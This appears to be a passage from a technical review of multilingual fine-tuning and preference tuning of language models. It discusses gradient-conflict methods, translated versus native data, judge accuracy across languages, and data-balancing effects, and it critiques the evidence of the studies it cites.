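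Li and colleagues tested directly for interference by comparing joint training with single-language training, and found no average loss. With the same 1,000 prompts in total, the joint model matched the single-language models on Llama and beat them by 10 points on Gemma. They still conclude that the languages had been interfering with each other, because ConGrad outperformed unfiltered training.

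The average does hide losses on Llama. Joint training raised the four Romance languages by an average of 6.0 points, but the other six all fell, by an average of 3.3 points. Arabic dropped from 71.3% to 64.0% and Chinese from 71.2% to 64.6%. This looks much like the translation result, with related languages benefiting from each other and the rest getting worse.

This did not happen on Gemma, where joint training raised Arabic and Korean by about 25 points each and lowered French by one. The single-language Gemma models had been poor, and their average win rate fell from 49.1% in the first round to 38.1% in the fifth. Each was trained on only one language, so interference from other languages can't explain the decline. A more likely cause is that a small model scores its own answers badly.

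The losses on Llama could also come from having a tenth as many prompts per language. ConGrad raised Chinese to 74.5%, above the single-language model, so the shortage of Chinese prompts could be overcome. But it raised Arabic only to 65.2%. Arabic is the only language where the single-language model still did better, and ConGrad may have needed more Arabic data. With perhaps 200 test prompts per language, differences of 6 or 7 points are only suggestive.

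Filtering by reward margin, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, achieved much of the same gain without measuring conflict. A pair scored 5 and 1 is more likely to be in the right order than one scored 4 and 3. On Llama, this filter gained 4.1 points over unfiltered training, and ConGrad gained 6.7. On Gemma, the gains were 8.2 and 9.7. The filter was slightly ahead of ConGrad on Llama in the third and fourth rounds, so ConGrad's lead there comes from the final round.

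ConGrad may also be removing wrongly ordered pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in DPO reverses the direction of that pair's gradient. If the model mistakenly scores the worse of two German answers higher, the pair's gradient opposes those of the other German pairs, and its cosine with the consensus is likely to be low. ConGrad would then discard the pair even if German didn't conflict with the other nine languages at all.

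A simple control would filter German pairs by comparing each with the running average for German alone. If that worked as well as ConGrad, conflict between languages would not be needed to explain the gain. Li and colleagues did not run this control or report how often the languages' running averages conflicted. When no averages conflict, PCGrad changes nothing and the consensus is just their sum.

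The most informative comparison comes from training only on the pairs furthest from the consensus, which should do serious damage if conflicting pairs undo learning in other languages. On Llama, this lowered the win rate by only 2.1 points relative to training on a random half, whereas training on the pairs closest to the consensus raised it by 6.9. Keeping the pairs with the smallest reward margins was much worse, at 57.3% in the final round. Pairs that agree with the consensus seem to be especially good training data, but those that disagree do little harm.

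Adding languages did no visible harm either. In a further Llama run, Li and colleagues added Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Slovak. Without any filtering, the average for the original ten languages was 67.7%, up slightly from 66.5%.

The evidence from languages left out of the tuning data is mixed. In the last round on Llama, the average win rate in Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian was 72.6% with ConGrad, 71.9% with the reward-margin filter and 66.8% with no filter. On Gemma, ConGrad had a clearer lead after four rounds, at 68.4% against 64.0% for the reward-margin filter. ConGrad may therefore detect something in the gradients that the model's own scores don't capture, though it may not be conflict between languages.

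The filter discarded some good pairs. In one Chinese pair about a special dinner, the preferred answer described a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's secret recipe, and the rejected one described a Western banquet with roast beef. In an English pair, the preferred answer used puns to advertise an ice cream shop. A filter that favours what all languages share can make a model's Chinese answers less rooted in Chinese culture and its English answers less funny. A test built largely from translated prompts might not detect this.

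### Resolving conflicts inside the model

A conflict between two languages may affect only part of the network. The layers near the output have to produce different words for Arabic and Korean, but the middle layers may process both languages in much the same way. In the study that compared Telugu and Swahili models, Wang and colleagues found that some parameters serve particular languages even when all languages share the whole network.

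A conflict in one part of the model can be hidden when gradients are compared over the whole model. The dot product $g_1\cdot g_2$ for the whole model is the sum of the dot products for its parts, so if the middle layers contribute +3 and the last layers −1, the total is +2. PCGrad adjusts gradients only when their dot product is negative, so applied to the whole model it would leave the conflict in the last layers uncorrected.

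Hoang, Zhao and colleagues address this in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (June 2026). Software for training large models already splits the gradient into "buckets" of 500 million numbers each, by default, when passing it between processors. Their method resolves conflicts within each bucket as soon as it is ready, so the system never has to hold a complete gradient for any language.

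They tried PCGrad and two alternatives. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which would improve both languages by 0.42 in the example above. CAGrad stays near the average gradient while improving the least-improved language as much as possible.

For the first of their two experiments, neither of which involved preference tuning, the researchers machine-translated 1,630 English conversations and reasoning problems to get versions in eight languages, from English and Chinese to Bengali and Swahili. One baseline was ordinary joint tuning, and another was joint tuning with every language given equal weight in each update. The table gives the average score in the eight languages on reading comprehension, science, mathematics and general knowledge.

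| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Balanced tuning | PCGrad in buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

Balancing alone achieved about half of the total gain on the two Llama models, which is consistent with the idea that languages with more examples in a batch have more influence on the update. Conflict resolution then added 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the model and method, and also improved results in five languages that were not in the tuning data. On the Qwen models, ordinary tuning lowered scores, but PCGrad more than made up for the loss.

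The gains are consistent, but they don't closely match how much the languages conflict. Hoang and colleagues measured frequent, severe conflicts in Llama 3 8B, while the languages mostly agreed in Qwen3 8B. If the gains came from resolving conflict, Llama should have gained far more. Averaged over the three methods, the gain over balanced tuning was 1.3 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen.

Location did not seem to matter for quality either. The team repeated the Qwen experiments with buckets of several sizes, with boundaries that followed the layers, and with the whole model as one bucket. For any one method and model, average scores varied by at most 1.3 points, and smaller buckets had no consistent advantage. The practical benefit of working locally is lower memory use. Peak memory for Qwen3 8B was 61.3 GB with the default buckets and 85.9 GB with the whole model as one bucket. Llama 3 8B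 would have been a better test of whether location matters because its conflicts were more frequent.

The map of conflicts by layer also needs careful reading, because it shows the share of steps in which at least one pair of languages conflicts, and eight languages form 28 pairs. If each pair conflicted independently in only 5% of steps, 76% of steps would still have at least one conflict. Each language also had only 16 examples per step, so chance differences between examples could cause some of the conflicts.

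On Llama 3.1 8B, PCGrad and the other two methods all lowered scores for Swahili and Bengali. Swahili fell from 30.9 with balanced tuning to 29.8 with PCGrad and about 28 with the other two. These drops are exceptions, since the methods improved 79 of the 96 combinations of model, language and method, but Swahili and Bengali are the two weakest languages in the study.

Gains were larger in a second experiment, on translation. With four Southeast and South Asian languages, the best method for each model beat ordinary tuning by 3.1 to 4.3 points when translating into English, and by 0.9 to 1.6 points when translating from English. Balancing made almost no difference. The larger gains into English are the reverse of what we would expect from *Gradient Vaccine*, which found that gradients agree more when every language has the same output language.

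Conflict resolution may therefore help partly for some other reason, such as limiting how much tuning overwrites what the model had already learned. Comparing it with ordinary tuning at several lower learning rates would help check this. The experiments also include no single-language models for comparison, so they show that a different update rule works better, but not that training on one language was hurting performance in another.

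### When English examples get in the way

The clearest example of harm from an added language involves English. Developers who adapt an English-centred model to another language often translate a set of English instructions and train on both versions. *PROM* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the English originals help. They tuned Llama 2 7B separately for Arabic, Bengali, Greek, Malayalam, Marathi, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu and Thai, using translated Alpaca instructions and some translation exercises, with or without the English Alpaca data.

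On 11 tests of question answering and mathematics in the target languages, the models trained without English examples did better on eight and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other two. This can't be because English examples replaced target-language data, which was the same in both cases. The models with English also trained for longer, since they made three passes through a larger dataset.

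The scores were very low, though. The models with English examples gave exactly the right answer to 2.5% of reading questions on average. They solved 3.2% of the mathematics problems, on a test of 250 where each problem was worth 0.4 points. A model that had barely learned to answer in Malayalam may react differently to English data than a newer model with much more multilingual pretraining. For instance, Dhaliwal and colleagues generally found that combining English with another language helped Qwen-3 and Gemma-3.

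Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to gradients in the last layer, where the cosine similarity between gradients from English and target-language batches was much lower than between those from two target-language batches. They treat a low cosine as interference, but the gradients oppose each other only when the cosine is negative. Because the last layer is used to predict the next token, and Thai and English use different scripts, low similarity there may mean only that the two languages change different parameters.

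Their method, PROM, keeps the English data but applies it at layer 24 of 32, with a tenth of the weight, while the target language trains the final output. It relies on earlier evidence that Llama 2 often forms the next word in English in its middle layers before converting it to another language. PROM beat the models trained with ordinary English examples in nine of the 11 tests and lost none. Dropping the English data had already beaten those models in eight, so the data added little even when PROM kept it away from the output. In five of the tests, the model showed no sign of going through English to reach the target language, and in those cases PROM does not train on English.

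## Is poorer data in some languages to blame?

Much of the non-English data in these experiments was machine-translated from English. If a model gets worse in Swahili after joint tuning, its Swahili examples may be bad, in which case tuning on Swahili alone would hurt too. Bad examples in one language can also harm the others through the shared parameters. Either effect could look like interference in a comparison based only on the number of languages and examples.

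### One example on its way into Swahili

Suppose a developer uses machine translation to make a Swahili version of the coffee question, "How do I get coffee out of a cotton shirt?", and its two answers. Quality can drop as soon as the question is translated. A system that translates "get coffee out of" literally will produce a question about pouring coffee from a shirt, and the model will then train on that unrealistic question.

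Some prompts have no usable translation. To build *M-RewardBench*, a test for judges in 23 languages, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) ran 2,985 English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, through Google Translate. They kept 2,869 and dropped prompts that depend on English or are hard to translate. One of the dropped prompts asked for two rhymes for "moon", with "soon" and "loon" as the better answer. The Swahili for moon is "mwezi", and the translations of "soon" and "loon" don't rhyme with it. A tuning set without such checks would train the model to offer them as rhymes.

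The developer can translate the English answers or have a model write new ones in Swahili. Translation keeps the facts but tends to produce translationese. For example, "work in a little washing-up liquid" may become an odd phrase about labour. Writing new answers avoids this, but only if the model writes Swahili well. In *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), 20 native speakers of 12 languages rated a large model's explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Explanations written directly in the language averaged 2.87 for factual accuracy and 2.72 for logic, while those translated from English averaged 2.78 and 2.64. These differences are small compared with the variation in the ratings.

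A judge then has to pick the better answer. If the judge is weak in Swahili, it may pick the worse one, and DPO will train the model towards that answer.

Even a correct translation can be a poor fit for its readers. An answer that recommends washing-up liquid or a professional cleaner is less useful to someone who washes clothes by hand with bar soap. The larger problem may be missing questions. Translated English prompts cover what English speakers asked, so they include little about Tanzanian school exams or how to cook ugali.

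### What Okapi did, and what came later

Okapi (2023) took many of these risks at once. Its instructions were translated from an expanded version of Alpaca, and ChatGPT ranked the answers after they were translated back into English. ChatGPT judges best in English, but a translator can turn clumsy Swahili into smooth English, which hides the faults a Swahili reader would notice.

Okapi's data is still in use. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) trains on it and reports 52,000 instruction–answer pairs, 42,000 preference comparisons and 64,000 further prompts for reinforcement learning per language. Few languages have anything comparable, so quantity was not Okapi's weakness.

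Multilingual models without preference tuning outperformed Okapi's preference-tuned models, and Dang and colleagues suspected that translation artefacts were the cause. They also point out that repeatedly translating the same preference pairs leaves little variety in the data. But the models that beat Okapi's were newer and had different pretraining and instruction tuning, so their lead is weak evidence about the quality of Okapi's preference data. Dang and colleagues call the trade-off between the amount and the quality of multilingual data "difficult to isolate empirically".

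Later projects changed the weak steps. Dang and colleagues had one of their two models answer directly in each language, and ranked the answers without translating them back. Anugraha and colleagues took some of their prompts from the Aya Dataset, which volunteers wrote in their own languages, and used a judge they had trained on data in 72 languages. They then applied DPO to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared its answers in 23 languages with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Its win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% overall, and from 49.1% to 57.3% in English.

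Preference tuning in many languages can therefore work, but this doesn't show that better data was the reason. Okapi used older and weaker models at every stage, and nobody has repeated its recipe with a current model and judge.

### Native and translated examples in equal numbers

The cleanest evidence on translation comes from *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024), in which Chen, Yu and colleagues instruction-tuned each model on one language at a time, so no other language could interfere. They used the Spanish, Russian and Chinese parts of the Aya Dataset, which have 3,854, 423 and 3,944 examples respectively. For comparison, they translated equally large samples of the dataset's English part into each language with Google Translate or Command R. They tried both kinds of data on eight base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

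Models tuned on native data usually did better on tests that native speakers wrote, such as Russian reading questions and Chinese exams. They also did better on XQuAD, a translated test in which the model must find the answer in a passage. The source of the data made no clear difference on translated mathematics problems or a machine-translated version of MMLU.

Results on open-ended questions were mixed. GPT-4-Turbo scored the models trained on native data higher on questions translated from English, but not on questions people asked in the language itself. With Command R+ as the judge, native data helped the larger models slightly on the translated questions and not at all on the others. It is odd that native data helped only on translated questions, and with 50 questions per language, the pattern may be partly due to chance.

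On XQuAD and the open-ended questions, the advantage of native data over translated data grew as the models got better. A weak model fails for so many other reasons that slightly unnatural training text hardly matters. Early experiments with small models may therefore have made translated data look safer than it is for stronger ones.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether translation errors or missing local content did the harm. They translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back, which kept the original content but put it through a translator twice. Models trained on this data were still better than models trained on the ordinary translated data, which had been translated only once. So missing local content seems to have done more harm than translation errors.

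However, "local knowledge" may describe that content too narrowly. Volunteers working in Chinese and in English may have chosen different topics, different kinds of task and longer or shorter answers. Round-trip translation preserves all of these differences, so any of them could explain the result. All three languages are also well-resourced and have good translation systems. In Swahili or Kazakh, translation errors could easily be the bigger problem.

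### How often do judges pick the right answer?

M-RewardBench scores a judge by the share of answer pairs in which it prefers the one people chose, so guessing gives 50%. The prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning. Gureja and colleagues tested more than 20 models in 2024. The table gives overall accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo, which compares answers when prompted, and for three reward models that output a score.

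| Judge | Average | Portuguese | Turkish | Greek | Hebrew | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 72.9 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5 | 75.5 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 70.3 | 60.9 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 66.9 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 56.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo was almost equally accurate in every language, while the reward models did little better than chance in some. Relative to English, accuracy fell by about 3% on average for prompted judges and by more than 8% for reward models. For the ten best judges of either kind, the drop averaged 6.2 points on chat and 2.3 points on reasoning, where answers are easier to check.

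Some of these losses come from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, the translator that Dang and colleagues used for their training prompts, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.2%.

An inaccurate judge wastes much of the preference data. A wrongly ordered pair reverses the DPO gradient, so it cancels a correct one. If a judge is right with probability $p$ and its errors are random, the average gradient at the start of training is $2p-1$ times what perfect labels would give. With Tülu 2.5 as the judge, this factor is 50% in Portuguese and 13% in Hindi. A developer who used it to rank 10,000 pairs in each language would therefore have about four times as much usable signal in Portuguese. In a joint run, the weaker Hindi signal could be mistaken for interference from other languages.

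The calculation assumes that judges are as accurate on the training pairs as on the benchmark. Gureja and colleagues did not test whether tuning with higher-scoring judges produces better models, and they cite work on English in which better reward models did not reliably do so.

Newer judges have closed much of the gap. In tests by Anugraha and colleagues in October 2025, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 89.7% in English and 88.5% on M-RewardBench. Their version of it, trained to judge in 72 languages, scored 90.8% and 89.2%. However, we can infer little about Swahili from these scores. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a benchmark for judges of text and images, notes that none of the M-RewardBench languages counts as low-resource, and adds Bengali and Kazakh for that reason.

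### Higher scores for the same answer

A judge can rank answers correctly in every language and still give higher scores in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompted judges and four reward models on the answers in M-RewardBench. The judges' average scores for the same content differed between languages by up to half a point on a five-point scale, with higher scores for Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic than for English, French and Italian. The reward models also tended to give higher scores in languages with a smaller share of web text (rank correlation −0.81).

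In one case from the safety prompts, a reward model judged 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With the same cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

They describe the translations as professional work, whereas Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate and checked the results. The content is therefore only approximately the same. But clumsy translations should lower scores, so they probably don't explain the higher ones.

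The reward model's uncertainty may be part of the cause. Languages whose text was less predictable to the underlying model also scored higher. Within a single language, however, less predictable chat answers tended to score lower. Adding the language to a regression that already included predictability improved its predictions for every reward model, so uncertainty about the particular text can't be the whole explanation.

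Much of this bias cancels in preference tuning. Write the reward for answer $i$ as its true quality $q_i$ plus an offset $b_\ell$ for its language. RLOO then compares it with the average of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$R_i - \bar{R}_{-i} = (q_i + b_\ell) - (\bar{q}_{-i} + b_\ell) = q_i - \bar{q}_{-i}$$

The offset also disappears when a judge ranks two Hindi answers to make a DPO pair, but not if the model answers some English prompts in Hindi. Training could then reward the model just for switching languages, a risk that Zhou and colleagues point out.

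Offsets also affect data filtering. Suppose developers keep only examples that score above 4 out of 5. If Hindi answers get a half-point bonus, they pass with a true quality just above 3.5, so the filter leaves the Hindi data worse than the English data. Subtracting each language's offset reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Some differences remained, partly because scores vary more in some languages than in others. This uneven variation would also distort the reward-margin filtering tried with ConGrad if developers applied the same minimum margin to every language.

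### When one preference gives two training signals

Even a correctly ranked pair can train the model differently in two languages, because of how the model splits text into tokens. Common English words are often a single token, but the model's vocabulary contains few long pieces of Nepali, so the same sentence may need several times as many tokens in Nepali as in English. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so it depends on their number. In the data that Zhou and colleagues used, the total negative log-probability of the same content varied by a factor of 2.6 between languages, while the average per token was nearly constant.

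Suppose a model gives the better English answer a log-probability of −40 and the worse one −50. In a language with twice as many tokens, each as predictable as the English ones, the values are −80 and −100. A loss that multiplies the difference by $\beta = 0.1$ and applies $-\log\sigma$ is 0.31 in English and 0.13 in the other language. The lower loss makes it look as if the model has learned the preference better in the other language, so training gives that preference less weight. Standard DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so every language starts at the same loss, but the summed log-probabilities can still change at different rates during training.

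Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, designed a loss to compensate for such differences. They drop the reference model and add the ratio of the two log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

They use $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 in both languages because doubling both log-probabilities leaves it unchanged.

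The ratio has a less welcome property. Pokharel and colleagues describe it as growing when the model favours the preferred answer, but log-probabilities are negative, so it shrinks. If the model ranks the English pair correctly, the ratio term adds $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. If it has the two the wrong way round, the term adds $2 \times 1.25 = 2.5$. The term therefore works against the preference. The derivative shows by how much. For a given pair, the push to make the preferred answer more likely is proportional to

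$$\beta - \frac{\alpha}{|\log\pi(y_l\mid x)|}$$

With a rejected answer at −50, this is 0.06 rather than 0.10, and at −100 it is 0.08. Above −20, which a short and predictable sentence could reach, the sign flips and training makes the preferred answer less likely. The new term changes the balance between languages because it weakens the push less where answers have more tokens. This could correct an imbalance or create one, depending on which languages had the stronger push before. Pokharel and colleagues say that the difference under DPO is larger in English than in Nepali, the opposite of the invented example above, but they did not test this and had no Nepali data.

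They ran a small experiment, tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 800 translation pairs, 100 for each of eight languages, in a single pass of about 50 updates. In each pair, the rejected answer was a machine translation from English and the preferred answer was a human correction of it. Some pairs can't have taught the model anything. In the German example they print, for instance, the two answers are identical.

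After training, CAPO gave the corrected translation the higher probability 16% more often than DPO on average, though it did worse in English. GPT-4-Turbo also scored open-ended answers in seven languages from 1 to 10. The average score was 7.03 before tuning, 7.09 with DPO and 7.40 with CAPO. Nearly half of CAPO's lead came from Chinese, where it scored 7.62 and DPO scored 6.60. The German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07 with CAPO and 7.01 with DPO. On a test of following exact instructions, the two methods scored within 0.03 of each other, except for a rise from 0.23 to 0.29 on the strict score in Japanese.

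CAPO also had a lower training loss, but its formula guarantees that. When both answers are equally likely, the ratio term adds 2 and the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 for DPO before any training.

The gains are worth following up, but there is no evidence linking them to tokenisation. Pokharel and colleagues do not compare them with the number of tokens per sentence in each language. They did find that CAPO widened the gap between the two answers more in languages where the human correction differed more from the machine translation, with a correlation of −0.47 between similarity and improvement. With only eight languages, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. If it holds up, clearer differences between the paired answers would explain the gains just as well as fairer treatment of long token sequences does.

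### Showing the same examples again and again

Translation is attractive because natively written data is so uneven. A developer might have 100,000 good English examples and 1,000 Swahili ones. Instead of translating more, the developer can draw the Swahili examples more often. Temperature sampling does this by setting the probability of drawing from language $i$, which has $n_i$ examples, to

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

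At $T = 1$, each language appears in proportion to its data. Raising $T$ moves the shares closer together, and as $T$ grows without limit they become equal. At $T = 5$, English has a weight of $100{,}000^{0.2} = 10$ and Swahili $1{,}000^{0.2} \approx 3.98$, so Swahili gets $3.98/13.98$, or about 28% of the draws. The table assumes 101,000 draws in total.

| Temperature | Swahili share | Swahili draws | Passes over the Swahili data | Passes over the English data |
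|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.1% | about 9,200 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 28.5% | about 28,800 | 28.8 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 50.0% | 50,500 | 50.5 | 0.51 |

At $T = 5$, the model sees each Swahili example about 29 times and misses more than a quarter of the English data. The Swahili examples are the same 1,000 it sees at $T = 1$, so it may have memorized their answers rather than learned to write new ones. The averaged DPO objective, which gives every language the same weight, corresponds to the bottom row.

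Balancing also magnifies errors in the smaller languages' data. Suppose 20% of the Swahili examples are faulty because of bad translations or wrong rankings, compared with 2% of the English ones. At $T = 1$, the model trains on 200 faulty Swahili examples and 2,000 faulty English ones, or 2.2% of all draws. At $T = 5$, it trains on about 5,750 faulty Swahili draws and 1,450 faulty English ones, or 7.1%. The share of faulty draws more than triples with the same data, and most of those draws repeat the same 200 Swahili examples.

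Repeating the data doesn't correct a weak judge's errors either. When the pairs are new, random errors partly cancel, so a large sample still favors the better responses overall. But if a judge ranks 1,000 pairs with 56% accuracy, about 440 are in the wrong order, and they stay that way on every pass. A developer who raises $T$ and sees English get worse might blame competition between the languages, when the cause could be fewer English examples, overfitting to Swahili or more bad data.

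### Quality or the number of languages?

Chen and colleagues change the source of the data but use only one language and a fixed number of examples, so neither number can explain their results. *PROM* does the reverse. Lee and colleagues use the same translated data with and without English examples, so poor translation can't by itself explain why the English examples hurt.

The larger studies of language count don't separate the effect of data quality from the effect of adding languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues used the same problems in every language, but the translations were probably worse in Swahili than in Spanish. Swahili and Bengali still gained the most, so poor translation can't have done overwhelming damage in those languages, at least on tasks with exact answers. In the DPO runs by Dang and colleagues, the share of translated answers rose with the number of languages. In the ConGrad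 runs, the model ranked its own answers, perhaps less accurately in Korean than in English.

A better experiment would test native and translated data, each in one language and in many. Chen and colleagues came closest to this. They found that multilingual tuning could close the gap between translated and native data on tests with fixed answers, but not on open-ended generation. A lower learning rate had a similar effect, which suggests that both methods keep the model from fitting the translated examples too closely. If so, some of the apparent transfer between languages in experiments on translated data may come from the model picking up fewer of that data's faults.

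## Does helpfulness learned in one language carry over to others?

Few developers can collect good examples in every language they want to serve, so they rely on training in one language to improve answers in others. They need fewer Korean examples, for instance, if the model learns more from English, Japanese or Spanish ones. Preference judgements are even scarcer, so developers also want to know whether a reward model trained on English preferences can score Korean answers.

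### Adding languages to 10,000 English examples

For each single-task run in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 English examples and added between 0 and 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which had no tuning examples. They updated every parameter of three pretrained models: Aya 23 at 7 and 35 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion.

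For the first of three tasks, instruction following, GPT-4o rated answers to 200 prompts per language from 1 to 5. Summarisation was scored by RougeL, the overlap with a reference summary from 0 to 1, and mathematics by the percentage of grade-school problems solved. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores for each language. Its column headings show the number of examples per non-English training language.

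| Model and task | Seen: 0 | 400 | 5,000 | Unseen: 0 | 400 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 7B, instructions | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Aya 7B, summaries | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Aya 7B, mathematics | 23 | 38 | 46 | 20 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 2.61 | 2.82 | 3.12 | 1.89 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Llama 8B, summaries | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
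| Llama 8B, mathematics | 14 | 42 | 41 | 11 | 30 | 32 |
| Aya 35B, instructions | 4.21 | 4.25 | 4.24 | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Aya 35B, summaries | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Aya 35B, mathematics | 61 | 65 | 57 | 59 | 64 | 67 |

On the smaller Aya model, instruction following and summarisation levelled off after about 400 examples per language. The average score for the other languages, as a percentage of the English score, rose by 6.8 percentage points for instruction following, 8.7 for summarisation and 22.7 for mathematics. Mathematics kept improving up to 5,000 examples, but most of the gain came from the first 400, which raised average accuracy over the eight languages, including English, from 25% to 37%. Accuracy reached 41% with 5,000.

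This model's English performance did not decline, even when examples in other languages outnumbered English ones two to one. Its English rating rose from 4.19 to 4.26, and its mathematics score rose from 50% to 56%.

On Llama, Shimabucoro and colleagues report larger gains, of 12.3 points for instruction following, 14.7 for summarisation and over 40 for mathematics. But these gains are measured relative to the English score, so they also grow when English gets worse. Between the first and last summarisation runs, the English score fell from 0.30 to 0.26, while the average for the other languages rose only from 0.20 to 0.21. Most of the 14.7-point gain therefore seems to come from the drop in English. Longer training might explain that drop, but displacement can't, because all 10,000 English examples were still in the mix.

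### The gap between seen and unseen languages

Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that transfer does not close the gap between seen and unseen languages. However, the gap was already there after tuning on English alone, when all seven other languages were unseen, so it must have another cause, such as how well the model knew Arabic before tuning. For summaries, the gap may be partly an artefact of the measure. Japanese scored higher than English in all the runs behind the table's summarisation rows for the two Aya models, which probably reflects how RougeL handles Japanese text more than the quality of the summaries.

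A constant gap also means that the seen and unseen languages gained equally. With 400 examples in each seen language, instruction ratings on the smaller Aya model rose by almost 0.3 in both groups. So nearly all the benefit carried over to languages with no examples, much as Dang and colleagues found with RLOO.

In mathematics, by contrast, going from 400 to 5,000 examples raised accuracy from 38% to 46% in the languages seen in training, while accuracy in unseen languages stayed at 29%. The first few hundred examples may have taught the model how to set out a solution in languages other than English, which is useful in all of them. The next few thousand mostly helped in the languages it was trained on.

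Part of the difference comes from Korean, where accuracy fell from 34% with 2,000 examples per language to 18% with 5,000. Korean accuracy also fell from 36% to 14% in a separate mix of English, Japanese and Chinese, but stayed at 35% in a mix of English, Spanish and French. A drop this large in two separate runs is unlikely to be chance, so training on a lot of Japanese and Chinese mathematics may have interfered with Korean in this model. For instance, the model may have started to write its solutions to Korean problems in Japanese or Chinese. Neither of the other two models showed a similar drop.

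### Larger models need fewer extra examples

After tuning on the same 10,000 English examples and no Arabic ones, the 7-billion-parameter Aya solved 1% of the Arabic problems and the 35-billion-parameter one solved 60%. The larger model had evidently learned much more Arabic or mathematics in pretraining, and the English examples were enough to get it to apply what it had learned.

That left little room for the extra languages to improve results. On the larger model, average accuracy in mathematics rose from 62% to 66% at best, and the average instruction rating from 4.26 to 4.34. Except in summarisation, performance was about as good in unseen languages as in seen ones. This fits what Dhaliwal and colleagues found when they left Spanish and Japanese out of tuning.

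The scores for seen and unseen languages also moved together less closely on the larger model. In mathematics, their rank correlation during training was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the smaller Aya. This doesn't necessarily mean weaker transfer, because chance affects the correlation more when scores hardly change. Single runs were noisy even at this size. The Spanish mathematics score fell from 67% to 44% when the examples per language rose from 2,000 to 5,000, while the Portuguese score rose from 69% to 75%.

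### Training on three tasks together

Real assistants learn many tasks at once, so Shimabucoro and colleagues also trained the Aya models on all three tasks together. These runs used 15,000 English examples (5,000 per task) and up to 7,000 examples in each of the other four languages.

On the smaller model, instruction following and summarisation were about as good as before, but mathematics got worse. The best average mathematics score was 34%, compared with 41% when the model trained on mathematics alone. The researchers attribute this drop to interference from the other tasks, but the joint runs also had half as many English mathematics examples, which may be part of the cause.

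Accuracy also varied widely between runs with similar data. In the last three runs, the model solved 34%, 3% and then 48% of the Portuguese problems. An unstable answer format is a more likely cause than the model losing and then regaining the ability to do arithmetic in Portuguese. In the run with the most data, English accuracy reached 61%, higher than in any run on mathematics alone.

The larger model did better. Its average mathematics score rose from 59% to 69% as the number of examples in the other languages increased, ending slightly above its best result from training on mathematics alone. Much of the early rise came from Spanish, where its score started at only 27%.

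### Did different tasks need different scripts?

In another experiment on the smaller Aya, Shimabucoro and colleagues compared adding Spanish and French with adding Japanese and Chinese, up to 5,000 examples each. They conclude that instruction following and summarisation need data in non-Latin scripts, while mathematics does better with Latin-script data.

The evidence is stronger for instruction following. In Spanish, French and Portuguese, the average rating rose from about 3.95 to 4.02 with either the Japanese and Chinese data or the Spanish and French data. In Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, it rose from 3.40 to 3.63 with the Japanese and Chinese data but fell from 3.48 to 3.33 with the Spanish and French data.

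A shared script can't explain the gains in Korean and Arabic, because neither language uses Japanese or Chinese writing. The gains may come from fewer replies in the wrong language, which the researchers rated 1. A model trained only on replies in Latin letters may be more likely to answer a Korean question in English. For summaries, the choice of mix mattered mainly for Japanese, which scored 0.38 with Japanese training data and 0.34 without it.

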